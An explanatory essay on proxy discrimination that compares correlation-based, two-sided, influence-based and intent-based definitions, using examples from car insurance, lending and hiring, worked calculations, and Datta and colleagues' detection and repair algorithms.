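# Proxy discrimination by correlation and use: two-sided correlation, influence, and Prince and Schwarcz's account

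## What a proxy is and why removing race or sex from the data is not enough

Proxy discrimination is the use of a neutral-looking characteristic, such as a postcode or a credit score, in place of one that a decision must not depend on, such as race, sex or genetic risk. The term comes up wherever organisations use predictions to sort people, such as in insurance, lending, hiring and parole. Almost everyone condemns the practice, but people agree much less on what counts as an instance of it. Tschantz (2022) found this when he compared the published definitions in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*

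British car insurance illustrates the difficulty. Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the United Kingdom have not been allowed to charge men and women different prices. The ban followed the European Court of Justice's ruling in the Test-Achats case, and an amendment to the Equality Act 2010 brought it into British law (Newcastle University, 2016). The insurers' trade body, the ABI (2010), had published a forecast that premiums for women under 25 would rise by almost 25% and premiums for men of the same age would fall by 10%.

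The gap between men's and women's premiums did not close. lovemoney's *EU Gender Directive* reported figures from a price comparison site showing that the average policy was £592 for a man and £494 for a woman in January 2013, a difference of 20%. By the summer of 2017 it was £821 for a man and £649 for a woman, a difference of 27%. Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* obtained quotes for early 2025 from another site, Confused.com. They averaged £1,695 for drivers who gave their title as "Mr", £863 for "Mrs" and £720 for "Ms". Confused.com confirmed that the title does not directly affect the price. The head of a third site, Quotezone, attributed the difference to occupation, mileage, claims, convictions and similar risk factors.

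He may well be right. These are raw averages over people who differ in much besides their sex, so they cannot show whether the insurers' neutral features measure risky driving or only pick out men. A guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, written before the ban took effect, gives an example of each. An insurer that priced by shoe size would be using a substitute for sex, since shoe size has almost nothing to do with crashes. An insurer that charged builders more because they crash more would also charge men more on average, but the job itself might affect the risk.

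Race and postcode raise the same problem. Citizens Advice, a British charity, did exploratory research on only eight postcodes and found that people in those with a high proportion of people of colour paid at least £280 more for car insurance. Crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the difference. The insurers' association replied, in The National's *Ethnic minority drivers in UK pay more for car insurance* (2022), that its members never use ethnicity, and that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium if all other rating factors are equal. Both claims can be true, because insurers that never use ethnicity can still charge more in postcodes where many people of colour live.

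### How an insurer's model works

The argument uses four letters from Tschantz. T is the protected attribute, which a decision may not depend on. P is the suspected proxy, a facially neutral input (one that does not mention the protected attribute). Y is the outcome that the decision-maker wants to predict. Ŷ, read "Y-hat", is the resulting decision, which may be a prediction, price or choice. In car insurance, T might be sex, P occupation, Y next year's claims and Ŷ the premium. In Tschantz's own example, lending, T is race, P is zip code, Y is loan default and Ŷ is a credit score.

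A car insurer cannot know which of its customers will crash, so it sorts them into groups by what it knows about them and charges each group roughly what it expects that group's claims to cost, plus expenses and profit. Competition pushes insurers to sort finely. If a rival works out which people with poor credit scores are good risks, it can offer them a lower price and leave the first insurer with the bad ones.

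Insurers now sort applicants with a statistical model. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, describe the usual procedure. The insurer assembles records of past policyholders, listing each person's characteristics and the amount it paid out. In "training", a learning algorithm searches for a rule that turns the characteristics into predictions close to those payouts. The insurer then applies the rule to new applicants, whose claims are not yet known. If builders in the old records cost £600 a year and teachers £400, and the model has no other information, it will predict £600 for the next builder, even though nobody has given it a theory of why builders cost more.

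P and T are correlated when knowing one improves a guess about the other. For example, if most people in a district belong to an ethnic group that is a small minority nationally, an address there is evidence about a person's ethnicity. Correlation comes in degrees and exists whether or not anyone uses it.

The other idea, holding a variable fixed, can mean two things. An analyst can compare only people who share a value, for instance men and women who drive the same number of miles. An analyst who has the model can also take one applicant's file, change the occupation from "teacher" to "builder", leave every other entry alone and run the model again. If the price changes, occupation has influence on the decision. Comparing the average price for builders with the average for teachers would not establish this, because builders may also drive further and own different vehicles, which would affect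 the averages too.

Tschantz expresses the distinction in symbols. Pr[Ŷ=y | P=p] is the probability of a decision among people who have the value p, while Pr[Ŷ=y | do(P=p)] is its probability when somebody sets the feature to p. He illustrates this with a parole board that has a model for predicting reconviction. The board can ask how often the prisoners whom the model marks as safe stay out of trouble, or how often prisoners would stay out of trouble if it overrode the model and released everyone. The answers will differ, and the board would have to release everyone to measure the second directly.

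### What deletion leaves behind

The obvious way to obey a ban on using T is to remove T from the data, which computer scientists call "blindness" or "unawareness". Writing about lending in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) states the now common view that blindness alone is not enough with machine learning, because zip codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as the protected attribute.

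*Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) uses a simulation to test the effect of removing race from lending data. Gillis and Spiess started from records of mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990, generated artificial defaults, and trained an algorithm on 2,000 simulated borrowers with about fifty variables each. They then predicted default for 2,000 new borrowers using three sets of inputs. The predictions for white, Black and Hispanic borrowers differed when race was included, and much of the difference remained when it was removed. When they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

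This is strong evidence that deletion does not equalise predictions, but it is weaker evidence about proxies than it looks. In Gillis and Spiess's simulation, race had no direct effect on default, and the groups differed in risk only because they differed in other recorded attributes. A model that used those attributes well would produce a racial gap in predictions even if none of them stood in for race. Whether they still count as proxies depends on the definition.

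Evidence of something closer to substitution comes from a real motor insurance portfolio. According to a summary by City St George's, University of London (2023), a report by Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich found that standard pricing models would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and business necessity

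US law has two main theories of discrimination, and much of the writing on proxies takes them for granted. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute. Decisions based on a neutral feature can still be disparate treatment. Prince and Schwarcz cite *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), in which a company had fired an employee shortly before his pension vested. The Supreme Court held that firing him over his pension was not in itself age discrimination, because years of service are distinct from age even though the two are correlated. The case would have been different if the company had targeted employees by pension status on the assumption that they were likely to be older.

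Disparate impact covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even without discriminatory intent. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had kept Black employees in its lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when the federal ban on employment discrimination took effect, it began to require two aptitude tests, in addition to a high school diploma, from new employees seeking jobs in any other department. In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, but the US Supreme Court still ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

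An employer can answer such a claim with the defence of business necessity. Duke Power could not, because it had adopted its requirements without any real study of whether they predicted performance, and employees who had never met them were doing their jobs well. As the US Supreme Court later worded the test in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even then, it can lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have served its purpose. The defence is a poor fit for predictive models because a feature that forecasts insurance claims accurately has a business purpose almost by definition, even when it forecasts them only by identifying the protected group.

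Disparate impact claims are also not available everywhere. Prince and Schwarcz note that federal employment and housing law recognise them, while state insurance law generally does not. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to "deprioritize" disparate impact, although UpCounsel's *LECTL* points out that private employment suits can still go ahead.

### Redlining and "rational" discrimination

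Redlining, the classic example of proxy discrimination, was deliberate. In the mid-twentieth century, federal and state laws began to forbid banks and insurers to discriminate by race. Many responded by refusing to serve neighbourhoods where most residents were Black. They gave other reasons in public, but Prince and Schwarcz write that in many cases the firms specifically wanted fewer Black customers and used neighbourhood to exclude them without recording anyone's race. The more closely address was linked to race, the better this worked. This is disparate treatment, carried out through neighbourhood (P) instead of race (T). Redlining was also poor underwriting, since studies that Prince and Schwarcz cite found that the excluded areas were less risky than the firms' refusals implied.

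Sometimes the protected attribute really does predict the outcome. "Rational" or statistical discrimination means treating groups differently because they differ on average in something the decision-maker legitimately cares about. The word "rational" means that the practice serves the firm's interests, not that it is justified. For example, young men cost more to insure as drivers, on average, than young women, and an insurer that charges them more for this reason is not acting out of dislike. Some laws forbid such discrimination anyway. Britain bans insurers from pricing by sex, and the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act stops health insurers and employers from using genetic test results, even those that might predict illness very well.

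Bans of this kind create a problem that did not arise with redlining. When T predicts Y, taking T out of the data removes useful information, and any feature correlated with T can bring some of it back. An insurer may keep such a feature because it improves forecasts, without intending or even noticing this effect. Prince and Schwarcz still count this as proxy discrimination if the feature is useful at least partly because of its link with the protected group. Other definitions do not consider why the feature is useful.

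### Two hundred policyholders and four tests

A small invented portfolio of 200 policyholders is enough to compare the definitions. Of these, 100 have the protected attribute (T=1) and 100 do not (T=0). The feature, say an address in a certain district, is present (P=1) for 80 people in the protected group and 20 of the others.

| | P=1 | P=0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T=1 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| T=0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
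| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

These counts show only how the feature and the attribute are correlated. They don't show who makes claims, whether the insurer uses the address or, if it does, why.

Four tests set different conditions for proxies or proxy use. Under the correlation test, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the protected attribute. The two-sided correlation test, Tschantz's name for a definition by Datta and colleagues, also requires the protected attribute to predict the feature. Under the correlation-plus-influence test, proxy use occurs when a feature is correlated with the protected attribute and changing only that feature can change the decision. The induced-use test, which Tschantz calls "capacity induced proxy use" and attributes to Prince and Schwarcz, requires that the decision-maker use the feature because it is correlated with the protected attribute.

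## Tests that look only at correlation, in one direction or in both

The simplest definition counts a feature as a proxy for whatever it is correlated with. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, used the word this way in a 2016 interview when she said that zip code "of course is a proxy for race in our segregated society". Tschantz quotes her as an example. Fagan uses the same idea in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* when he worries about a lender that rejects people because of their high school, or an employer whose promotion algorithm penalises paternity leave.

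Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, places this definition in a larger family of statistical accounts. She separates these from accounts based on how the correlation came about and those based on what the decision-maker intended. A pure correlation test can be run without knowing the history, the motives, or even the model, which is much of its appeal.

### Guessing the protected attribute

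One way to measure the link is a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two do not rise or fall together. In the invented portfolio of 200 policyholders, the coefficient for the district address is 0.6. Another way is to count correct guesses. Somebody who guesses that everyone in the district belongs to the protected group, and that nobody outside it does, is right for 160 of the 200 policyholders, or 80%. Without the address, the same person could do no better than 50%.

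Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, extended the guessing test from a single feature to everything the decision-maker knows. They imagine an employer, Alice, who picks applicants with an algorithm that does not use the protected attribute, and an auditor, Bob, who can see the data that go into the algorithm but not the algorithm itself. Bob trains his own model to guess each applicant's protected attribute from those data. If his model cannot guess the attribute, Alice's algorithm cannot reconstruct it from the data either.

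They score Bob by his balanced error rate, the average of his error rate in the protected group and his error rate among everyone else. Simple accuracy would mislead because, if 95% of the applicants were white, Bob could be 95% accurate by always guessing "white". His balanced error rate would then be 50%, the same as if he tossed a coin. On the 200 policyholders, he is wrong about 20% of each group, so his balanced error rate is 20%.

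Feldman and colleagues then connected Bob's guesses to the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In their version of the rule, a selection process has a disparate impact if the protected group's success rate is no more than 80% of the majority's. Bob can use the process's decisions as a basis for his guesses. Suppose Alice hires 40% of the protected applicants and 50% of the others, a ratio of 80%. If Bob guesses "majority" for everyone she hired and "protected" for everyone she rejected, he is wrong about 40% of the protected group and 50% of the others, an average of 45%. In general, wherever a disparate impact is possible, somebody can guess the protected attribute with a balanced error of at most ½ − β/8, where β is the share of the protected group that the process selects. If nobody can guess that well, no algorithm using the same data can have a disparate impact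 while selecting that share of the protected group.

The guarantee weakens as β shrinks. A firm that hired one in a thousand majority applicants and no protected applicants would fail the 80% rule as badly as possible, yet guesses based on its decisions would have a balanced error of 49.95%. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) contains a general proof that a decision with an error arbitrarily close to 50% can have a disparate impact.

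The test is therefore more useful for showing that data can't be used to discriminate than for showing that anyone has discriminated. Bob's 20% error on the 200 policyholders proves only that an insurer could use the address to discriminate, for instance by refusing everyone in the district.

Averages over a whole population can also hide a feature that is decisive for a few people. Hellman mentions having attended Wellesley College, a women's college in Massachusetts, as a possible proxy for sex. Suppose that half of 1,000 applicants are women, and five of the women went to Wellesley. The correlation coefficient between attending Wellesley and sex is only about 0.07, and knowing who went there raises the share of applicants whose sex can be guessed correctly from 50% to 50.5%. But attendance reveals the sex of all five graduates, and any penalty a model applied for it would fall only on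 women.

### Choices that change the answer

Whether an input correlates with a protected attribute can depend on the population, so anyone applying a correlation test has to choose one. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool with an input that is uncorrelated with the protected attribute worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. The vendor markets the tool everywhere, but most of its customers are in Atlanta. He doubts that there is a natural answer to whether the input is a proxy.

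The reversal is easy to reproduce. Let P record whether a policyholder lives in the centre of town. In the first town, as before, 80 of the 100 members of the protected group and 20 of the 100 others have P. In a second town, 20 of the 100 members and 80 of the 100 others do. The coefficient is 0.6 in the first town, −0.6 in the second and exactly zero when an auditor pools them. An insurer that charged extra for a central address in both towns would charge the protected group more on average than the others in the first town and less in the second.

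The auditor must also decide what to hold fixed. Tschantz's example is the language that a person speaks at home. Speaking Polish is strong evidence that a person living in Britain is an immigrant, but poor evidence worldwide, because most Polish speakers live in Poland. One could say that language is a proxy for immigration, that it is a proxy only given the country, or that language and country together are a proxy. If the auditor conditions on many features at once, the groups become so small that some will show a correlation by chance. A regression model avoids this by estimating one relationship across all the groups, but then the auditor has to choose the model.

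In the extreme case, two features that reveal nothing separately reveal everything together. Tschantz builds one with "exclusive or", or xor, an operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose that P equals T xor another feature, X₁, and that X₁ is as random as a coin toss. Spread over 200 people, it looks like this:

| X₁ | P | T | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
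| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 |

Half of the people with P=1 are in the protected group, and so are half of those with P=0, so P has zero correlation with group membership, T. The same is true of X₁. But T equals P xor X₁, so anyone who knows both can work out T for every person. An auditor who tested each input separately would find no correlation with T.

Bob would catch this pair if his model could compute an xor. Feldman and colleagues found in their experiments that a better classifier is a more sensitive detector. They present this as an advantage, since the same software that finds subtle proxies can expose them. It also means that a data set might pass with one auditor and fail with another.

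Whether a feature is used as a proxy also depends on the firm's algorithm. Tschantz describes a protected attribute that equals the product of two inputs, and a third input that equals the product plus some noise. A linear model, which can only add up weighted inputs, could not easily reconstruct the attribute from the first two, so it may use the third instead. A more flexible model could multiply the first two and leave the third unused. So a more powerful algorithm is not always more likely to use a given feature as a proxy.

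A firm and an auditor may dispute whether a correlation is real if the firm trains its model on one set of records and the auditor tests it on another. Statistical significance does not settle how strong a correlation has to be, either. Hardly any association is exactly zero, so a large enough sample will make almost every one significant, however trivial (Kraemer 2009, *Epidemiological Methods*). Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, raise the same objection to audits of insurance prices and add that a small sample can miss a real violation.

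Tschantz also considers people who act on correlations that do not exist. The legal scholar Larry Alexander objected to decisions based on inaccurate stereotypes because they cause needless harm. An employer who wrongly believed that a hobby was common in an ethnic group, and rejected applicants who had it, would be trying to use a proxy. An auditor could count such cases by measuring correlation using the decision-maker's beliefs instead of the facts. The drawback, Tschantz remarks, is that "bigots get to think proxies into existence", since a mistaken belief would be enough to make the hobby a proxy.

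### A genetic test that predicts a disease

An auditor who wants to label a feature a proxy will usually succeed, because there are so many ways to find a correlation. Tschantz calls this "proxy fishing" and thinks that nearly any two interesting variables are at least weakly correlated. O'Neil ran into the same problem in her interview, where she asked how anyone is supposed to choose attributes when race has so many proxies.

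Requiring a minimum strength of correlation would shorten the list, but it would not deal with Tschantz's best counterexample, in which a clinic wants to predict who will get sickle cell anaemia. T is race, Y is the disease and P is the result of a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele, the gene variant that causes the disease. The test result is correlated with race because the allele is more common in some racial groups than in others. But the clinic has an obvious reason, unrelated to race, to use the test. Tschantz finds it odd to call the result a proxy for race, and odder still to call its use proxy discrimination, however strong the correlation.

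This seems right, and it shows that the correlation test leaves out Y, since it compares only P with T. An older definition from medicine includes Y. Kraemer, Stice and colleagues gave it in *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* (2001) to help sort out the many things that predict psychiatric disorders. In Tschantz's paraphrase, their definition of a proxy requires that T be more strongly associated with Y than P is. Under this definition, a genetic test that predicts a disease better than race does is not a proxy for race.

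The original definition is stricter than the paraphrase. For Kraemer and colleagues, B is a proxy risk factor for A if the two are correlated, B does not come before A in time, and A "dominates". A dominates only if it predicts the outcome better than B alone, having both, or having at least one. In one of their hypothetical populations, A and B are imperfect measures of the same underlying trait. Agreement with the outcome, corrected for chance, is 81.9% for A, 75.1% for B, and 89.2% for having at least one of them. The paraphrased condition holds because A predicts the outcome better than B does, but the two count as "overlapping" risk factors because having at least one predicts it better than A alone, so B adds something of its own.

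The definition gives sensible results when applied to car insurance. Sex comes before shoe size and occupation in time. If sex predicts crashes and shoe size adds nothing to the prediction, shoe size is a proxy for sex. If being a builder predicts crashes better than sex does, or improves the prediction when combined with it, occupation is what Kraemer and colleagues call a mediator, a possible step on the way from sex to crashes.

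Their aim, though, was to get closer to the causes, so they advise researchers to set a proxy risk factor aside once they have identified the factor behind it. An insurer under a ban has to give up the stronger factor instead, which leaves it with the proxy. Dominance is also all or nothing, which is awkward for a regulator. A feature that owed most of its predictive power to race could escape the definition because it owed a little to something else.

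Correlation tests may also miss some proxies. Hellman describes the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson's view that a feature is a proxy when a decision-maker's use of it to pick out certain people traces back to acts of discrimination against the protected group. The feature does not have to correlate with membership in that group today. On her account, a bank that still refused loans in a neighbourhood because an earlier manager had wanted to exclude its Black residents could be using a proxy for race even after the residents had changed, and no test run on current data would find it.

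### Requiring each to predict the other

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, tightened the correlation itself. They define a perfect proxy as a feature that carries the same information as the protected attribute, no less and no more. In the notation used here, there must be a function f that turns the feature into the protected attribute and a function g that turns the protected attribute back into the feature, each without error:

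Pr[T = f(P)] = 1 and Pr[P = g(T)] = 1.

This is perfect two-sided correlation. The functions f and g allow P to qualify even when its labels differ from T's. For example, a feature that is always 0 when T is 1, and 1 when T is 0, carries the same information as T, but it would not qualify if Datta and colleagues had required P and T to be equal.

Requiring g needs more justification, since a firm that wants to discriminate only has to infer T from P. Datta and colleagues defend the requirement with the example of a bank that makes home loans in four zip codes. Two, w₁ and w₂, are white and two, b₁ and b₂, are Black. The bank lends in w₁ and b₁, perhaps because they are suburban, and refuses the rest. An applicant's zip code reveals their race, so under a one-sided test the bank's use of it would count as proxy discrimination. But the bank only asks whether the applicant lives in w₁ or b₁,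 and the answer reveals nothing about race. If it asked instead whether the applicant lived in b₁ or b₂, the answer and the applicant's race would each predict the other exactly, so the two-sided definition would count that answer as a proxy.

Requiring prediction in both directions also has a practical motivation. Given enough inputs, almost any protected attribute can be predicted from all of them together, so a ban on everything that predicts it would rule out most models that learn from data. Requiring that the attribute also predict the proxy narrows the search to the part of the input that matches the attribute. If only the last digit of the zip code tracked race, the proxy would be that digit rather than the whole code.

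Perfect proxies are rare, so Datta and colleagues also give a graded measure. It uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that the answer to one yes-or-no question removes, and a choice among n equally likely options has log₂ n bits. H(P,T) is the uncertainty about the feature and the protected attribute together. H(P|T) is what remains uncertain about the feature for somebody who already knows the protected attribute, and H(T|P) is the reverse. The measure is

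1 − [H(P|T) + H(T|P)] / H(P,T).

The measure of association is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 when the feature and the protected attribute are independent. The analyst picks a threshold, ε, and treats any feature whose score is at least ε as a proxy.

For the 200 policyholders, H(T) is 1 bit because the two groups are equally large. Within each group the feature splits 80 to 20, so H(P|T) is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. The table is symmetrical, so H(T|P) is also 0.72, and H(P,T) is 1 + 0.72 = 1.72. The score is 1 − 1.44/1.72, or about 0.16. It is low despite the correlation of 0.6 because knowing the feature, which predicts the group with 80% accuracy, removes only 0.28 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about who is in the protected group.

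### The locker and the locker room

Tschantz tests the two-sided definition on a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. A person's sex and the room they use each reveal the other, so the room is a perfect proxy. A person's locker reveals their sex just as reliably, because each locker is in one of the rooms, but their sex doesn't reveal which locker they use, because each room has many.

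Suppose that each room has 50 lockers and that members use all 100 equally. The locker then has log₂ 100, or about 6.64, bits of entropy. Knowing a member's sex still leaves 50 possible lockers, or about 5.64 bits, while knowing the locker is enough to determine the member's sex. The locker's score is 1 − 5.64/6.64, or about 0.15. The same calculation for the bank's zip codes assumes that all four have equal populations and are completely segregated.

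| Feature | Correct guesses of T | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|
| Address in the district | 80% | 0.16 |
| Locker room | 100% | 1 |
| Individual locker | 100% | 0.15 |
| Full zip code | 100% | 0.5 |
| Lives in b₁ or b₂ | 100% | 1 |
| Lives in w₁ or b₁ | 50% | 0 |

The address scores slightly higher than the locker, even though the address is wrong about one policyholder in five and the locker is never wrong. The locker's score also depends on how many lockers the gym has. It would be 0.30 with five in each room and 0.10 with 500, although a locker number would reveal just as much about its user in every case. Real zip codes and occupations also have many values, so the measure will tend to give them low scores in their raw form.

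Tschantz thinks many people will find the result for the locker counterintuitive, because a proxy is meant to predict its target and nobody needs to predict the proxy from the target. Datta and colleagues replied in a personal communication that it is more precise to say the locker can yield a proxy, because a model can use it to compute the room, and the room is the proxy.

The reply is consistent with the zip code example, and it means that an auditor has to examine more than a list of the model's inputs. The model may compute the proxy in an intermediate step, so Datta and colleagues search those steps. But a model may not contain such a step. Imagine a price list that gives each of the 100 lockers a different price, with every price in the men's room higher than every price in the women's. Each man would pay more than each woman. But the price would identify the locker, so it too would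 score only 0.15, and a plain list of prices has no separate step that computes the room.

Two-sided correlation can also flag too many features as proxies, for much the same reason as one-sided correlation. In another of Tschantz's cases, a model predicts which exit a gym member wants to be picked up at. The member's locker room predicts this very well, presumably because people leave by the nearest door. The locker room is still a perfect proxy for sex under the two-sided definition, even though sex has much less to do with the choice of exit than the locker room does. Two-sided scores also vary with the population and with the features the auditor holds fixed, as one-sided correlations do.

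### Correlation with the outcome as a second side

Legal writers sometimes describe proxies by a different pair of correlations. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, summarises an argument by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst about neutral factors that are highly correlated with membership of a protected group and also correlated with the outcome of interest. The first correlation is between P and T, and the second is between P and Y. Datta and colleagues instead consider both directions of the correlation between P and T, without reference to Y.

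Kim gives the example of Evolv, a company that analyses workforce data. Evolv found that the distance between an employee's home and workplace predicted how long the employee would stay in the job, but it left distance out of its hiring algorithm because where people live is correlated with race. Distance therefore has both of the correlations Kim describes, one with job tenure and one with race. The two-sided definition would require race to be a good predictor of a person's distance from work, which these correlations don't establish.

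A feature can fit either description without fitting the other. If men make more insurance claims than women, the individual locker is correlated with sex and with claims, so it fits Kim's description despite its score of 0.15. If a college used the locker room to predict exam marks unrelated to sex or to the room, the room would still be a perfect two-sided proxy, but it would not fit Kim's description. The sickle-cell test does fit Kim's description, since its result is correlated with race and predicts the disease. A link to the outcome is therefore not enough to distinguish a feature that predicts through its correlation with race from one that predicts for other reasons.

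## Adding influence: the feature must also change the decision

A correlation test can count an address as a proxy for race even if the insurer uses it only to post the policy documents. To exclude such cases, Datta and colleagues added influence to their two-sided correlation, so the feature must also change the decision. They called this combination "proxy use" and worked it out in full.

The definition applies to a model's program, the written steps that turn an applicant's data into a decision. An auditor splits the program in two. The first part is an intermediate computation, which takes some of the inputs and produces a result, U. The second part, m₂, takes U and whatever other inputs it needs, x, and produces the decision. Substituting the first part for U has to give back the original program. The auditor then asks whether U is a two-sided proxy for T and whether U has influence,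 meaning that there are values for which

m₂(x, u) ≠ m₂(x, u′).

If any way of splitting the program meets both conditions, the program has proxy use of T. The intermediate computation can be as small as a single input or as large as the whole program.

### Four banks

Datta and colleagues compare four banks. The first decides by race itself. The second lends in the white zip codes, w₁ and w₂, and refuses the Black ones, b₁ and b₂. The third is the bank that lends in w₁ and b₁. The fourth discriminates like the second but hides it by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in one and would probably turn it down. Interest in a loan is independent of race.

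Datta and colleagues state that race and outcome are uncorrelated at the fourth bank. That requires equal approval rates, so the bank must also turn away some white applicants. It could equalize the rates by lending to white applicants with high interest and Black applicants with low interest. The table assumes this rule, four zip codes of equal size, and high interest among half of each group.

| Bank | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Step examined | Proxy for race? | Influence? |
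|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | 100% | 0% | Applicant's race | Yes | Yes |
| Inferred use | 100% | 0% | "In w₁ or w₂?" | Yes | Yes |
| No use | 50% | 50% | "In w₁ or b₁?" | No | Yes |
| Masked use | 50% | 50% | "In b₁ or b₂?" | Yes | Yes |

The last two banks look the same to anyone who sees only each applicant's race and outcome, but their programs differ. The masked bank's program contains a step that works out whether the applicant lives in a Black zip code, and reversing the answer reverses the decision. This is proxy use, and it does harm despite the equal approval rates, because every Black applicant who really wants a loan is refused one. The answer to the third bank's question also changes the decision, but it is not correlated with race.

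### Measuring influence

A step that could change the decision for one applicant in a million hardly matters, so Datta and colleagues set a threshold for influence as well as for association. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate result scores at least ε on the two-sided measure and has an influence greater than δ. Influence is now a probability:

ι = Pr[m₂(X, U) ≠ m₂(X, U′)].

X stands for the inputs of a randomly chosen person, U for that person's intermediate result, and U′ for the intermediate result of a second person chosen independently. The influence ι is the chance that replacing U with U′ changes the output.

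Suppose the insurer of the 200 policyholders sets its prices by the district address alone. Half of them live in the district, so replacing a policyholder's address with a randomly chosen person's changes the price half the time, and the influence is 0.5. If the insurer used the address only for drivers under 25, and they made up a tenth of policyholders both inside and outside the district, the influence would be 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The address's association with the protected attribute would be 0.16 in both cases.

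The third bank fares worse under the graded version. The bare zip code is one of the model's inputs, so it also counts as an intermediate result. The zip code scores 0.5 on the two-sided measure, and swapping in a random applicant's zip code changes the decision half the time. An auditor would clear the bank only by setting ε above 0.5. With 1,000 equally populated and fully segregated zip codes, the score would drop to about 0.1, but Datta and colleagues use thresholds of about that size or lower in their experiments.

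### Why the auditor has to read the program

It would be simpler to judge a model by the decisions it gives for every possible input, however its programmers wrote it. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can have four properties that all seem reasonable:

- Explicit use: if T is an input and has influence, the model has proxy use of T.
- Preprocessing: if a model has proxy use, it still has it after somebody replaces one input with a formula that always computes the same value from the other inputs.
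- Dummy: adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- Independence: if the inputs are independent of T, the model does not have proxy use of T.

Their companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), gives the proof. The proof uses the same xor arrangement as the table of coin tosses above: P = X₁ xor T, and any two of T, P and X₁ are independent.

A model that outputs P xor T has proxy use of T by the first property. Adding an input X₁ that the model ignores doesn't change this, by the dummy property. Replacing P with the formula X₁ xor T preserves proxy use by the preprocessing property, but the output becomes (X₁ xor T) xor T, which equals X₁. The model now ignores T, so the dummy property allows T to be removed as an input. The remaining model takes X₁ and outputs X₁, and by these steps it should still have proxy use of T. But X₁ is independent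 of T, so by the last property the model cannot have proxy use of T.

Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by tying the definition to the program's text. The programs "(X₁ xor T) xor T" and "X₁" always make the same decisions, but only the first has proxy use, because changing one occurrence of T in it would change the output.

This is a serious drawback because an applicant has no reason to care which of two equivalent programs a bank runs, and a bank that wants to pass an audit can choose how to write its program. The masked bank could check b₁ and b₂ in separate steps. Each result would score only about 0.21 with race, and the highest score anywhere in the program would be the zip code's 0.5, so the program would no longer contain a perfect proxy. Datta and colleagues say they do not address deliberate evasion, and their method suits a firm that wants to find out what its own model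 is doing.

### Detection, judgement and repair

The detection algorithm computes the association with T and the influence of every expression in the program, and returns the expressions that exceed both thresholds. It finds every case that fits the definition, given the data and the way the program is written. It needs full access to the model and records that include the protected attribute. Firms often don't collect that attribute, so an auditor may have to infer people's race to run the check.

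The algorithm cannot determine whether a proxy use is acceptable. Datta and colleagues leave that to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a person or a committee, and reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for uses that the oracle rejects. In the companion paper, for example, the algorithm identified low study time as a proxy for drinking in a model that predicted which students would get poor grades. They thought this use appropriate because study time plainly matters to grades.

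If the oracle rejects a use, the repair algorithm replaces part of the program with a constant. It tries replacing the offending expression and nearby ones, finds the best constant for each, and keeps the change that reduces accuracy the least while bringing either association or influence below its threshold. A repair always exists because a constant carries no information about anyone.

They tried this on the Adult data set, about 48,000 records from US census data. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, which stood in for a loan decision. The first question in the tree was about relationship status. Since the possible answers included "husband" and "wife", it was a strong and influential proxy for gender. The repair algorithm kept this question but replaced a later one about education with a constant,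 which reduced the first question's influence enough to satisfy the thresholds. The bank's model would therefore have passed the audit while still using relationship status.

In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, the same researchers looked for proxies for marital status in the same data. Relationship status was again the obvious one, so they deleted it and retrained the model. The retrained model contained a new proxy, which combined being 31 or younger, being of one particular sex and having a capital loss of no more than $1,882.50. Its association and influence were both about 0.1. Deleting a proxy can thus fail for the same reason as deleting the protected attribute. Repairing the finished model avoids retraining but loses some accuracy. When the researchers planted artificial proxies in another model and removed them, the loss of accuracy was proportional to the proxy's influence.

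Their other two tests for discrimination are less persuasive. One used the promotion exams behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, taken by 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. When n posts were open, the department had to choose from the n + 2 highest scorers. The whole rule had an association of 0.044 with minority status, compared with 0.051 for its lieutenant branch and 0.060 for its captain branch. These differences are tiny for a sample of this size, but Datta and colleagues think they reveal what the dispute was about, since no one from the minority groups qualified for lieutenant.

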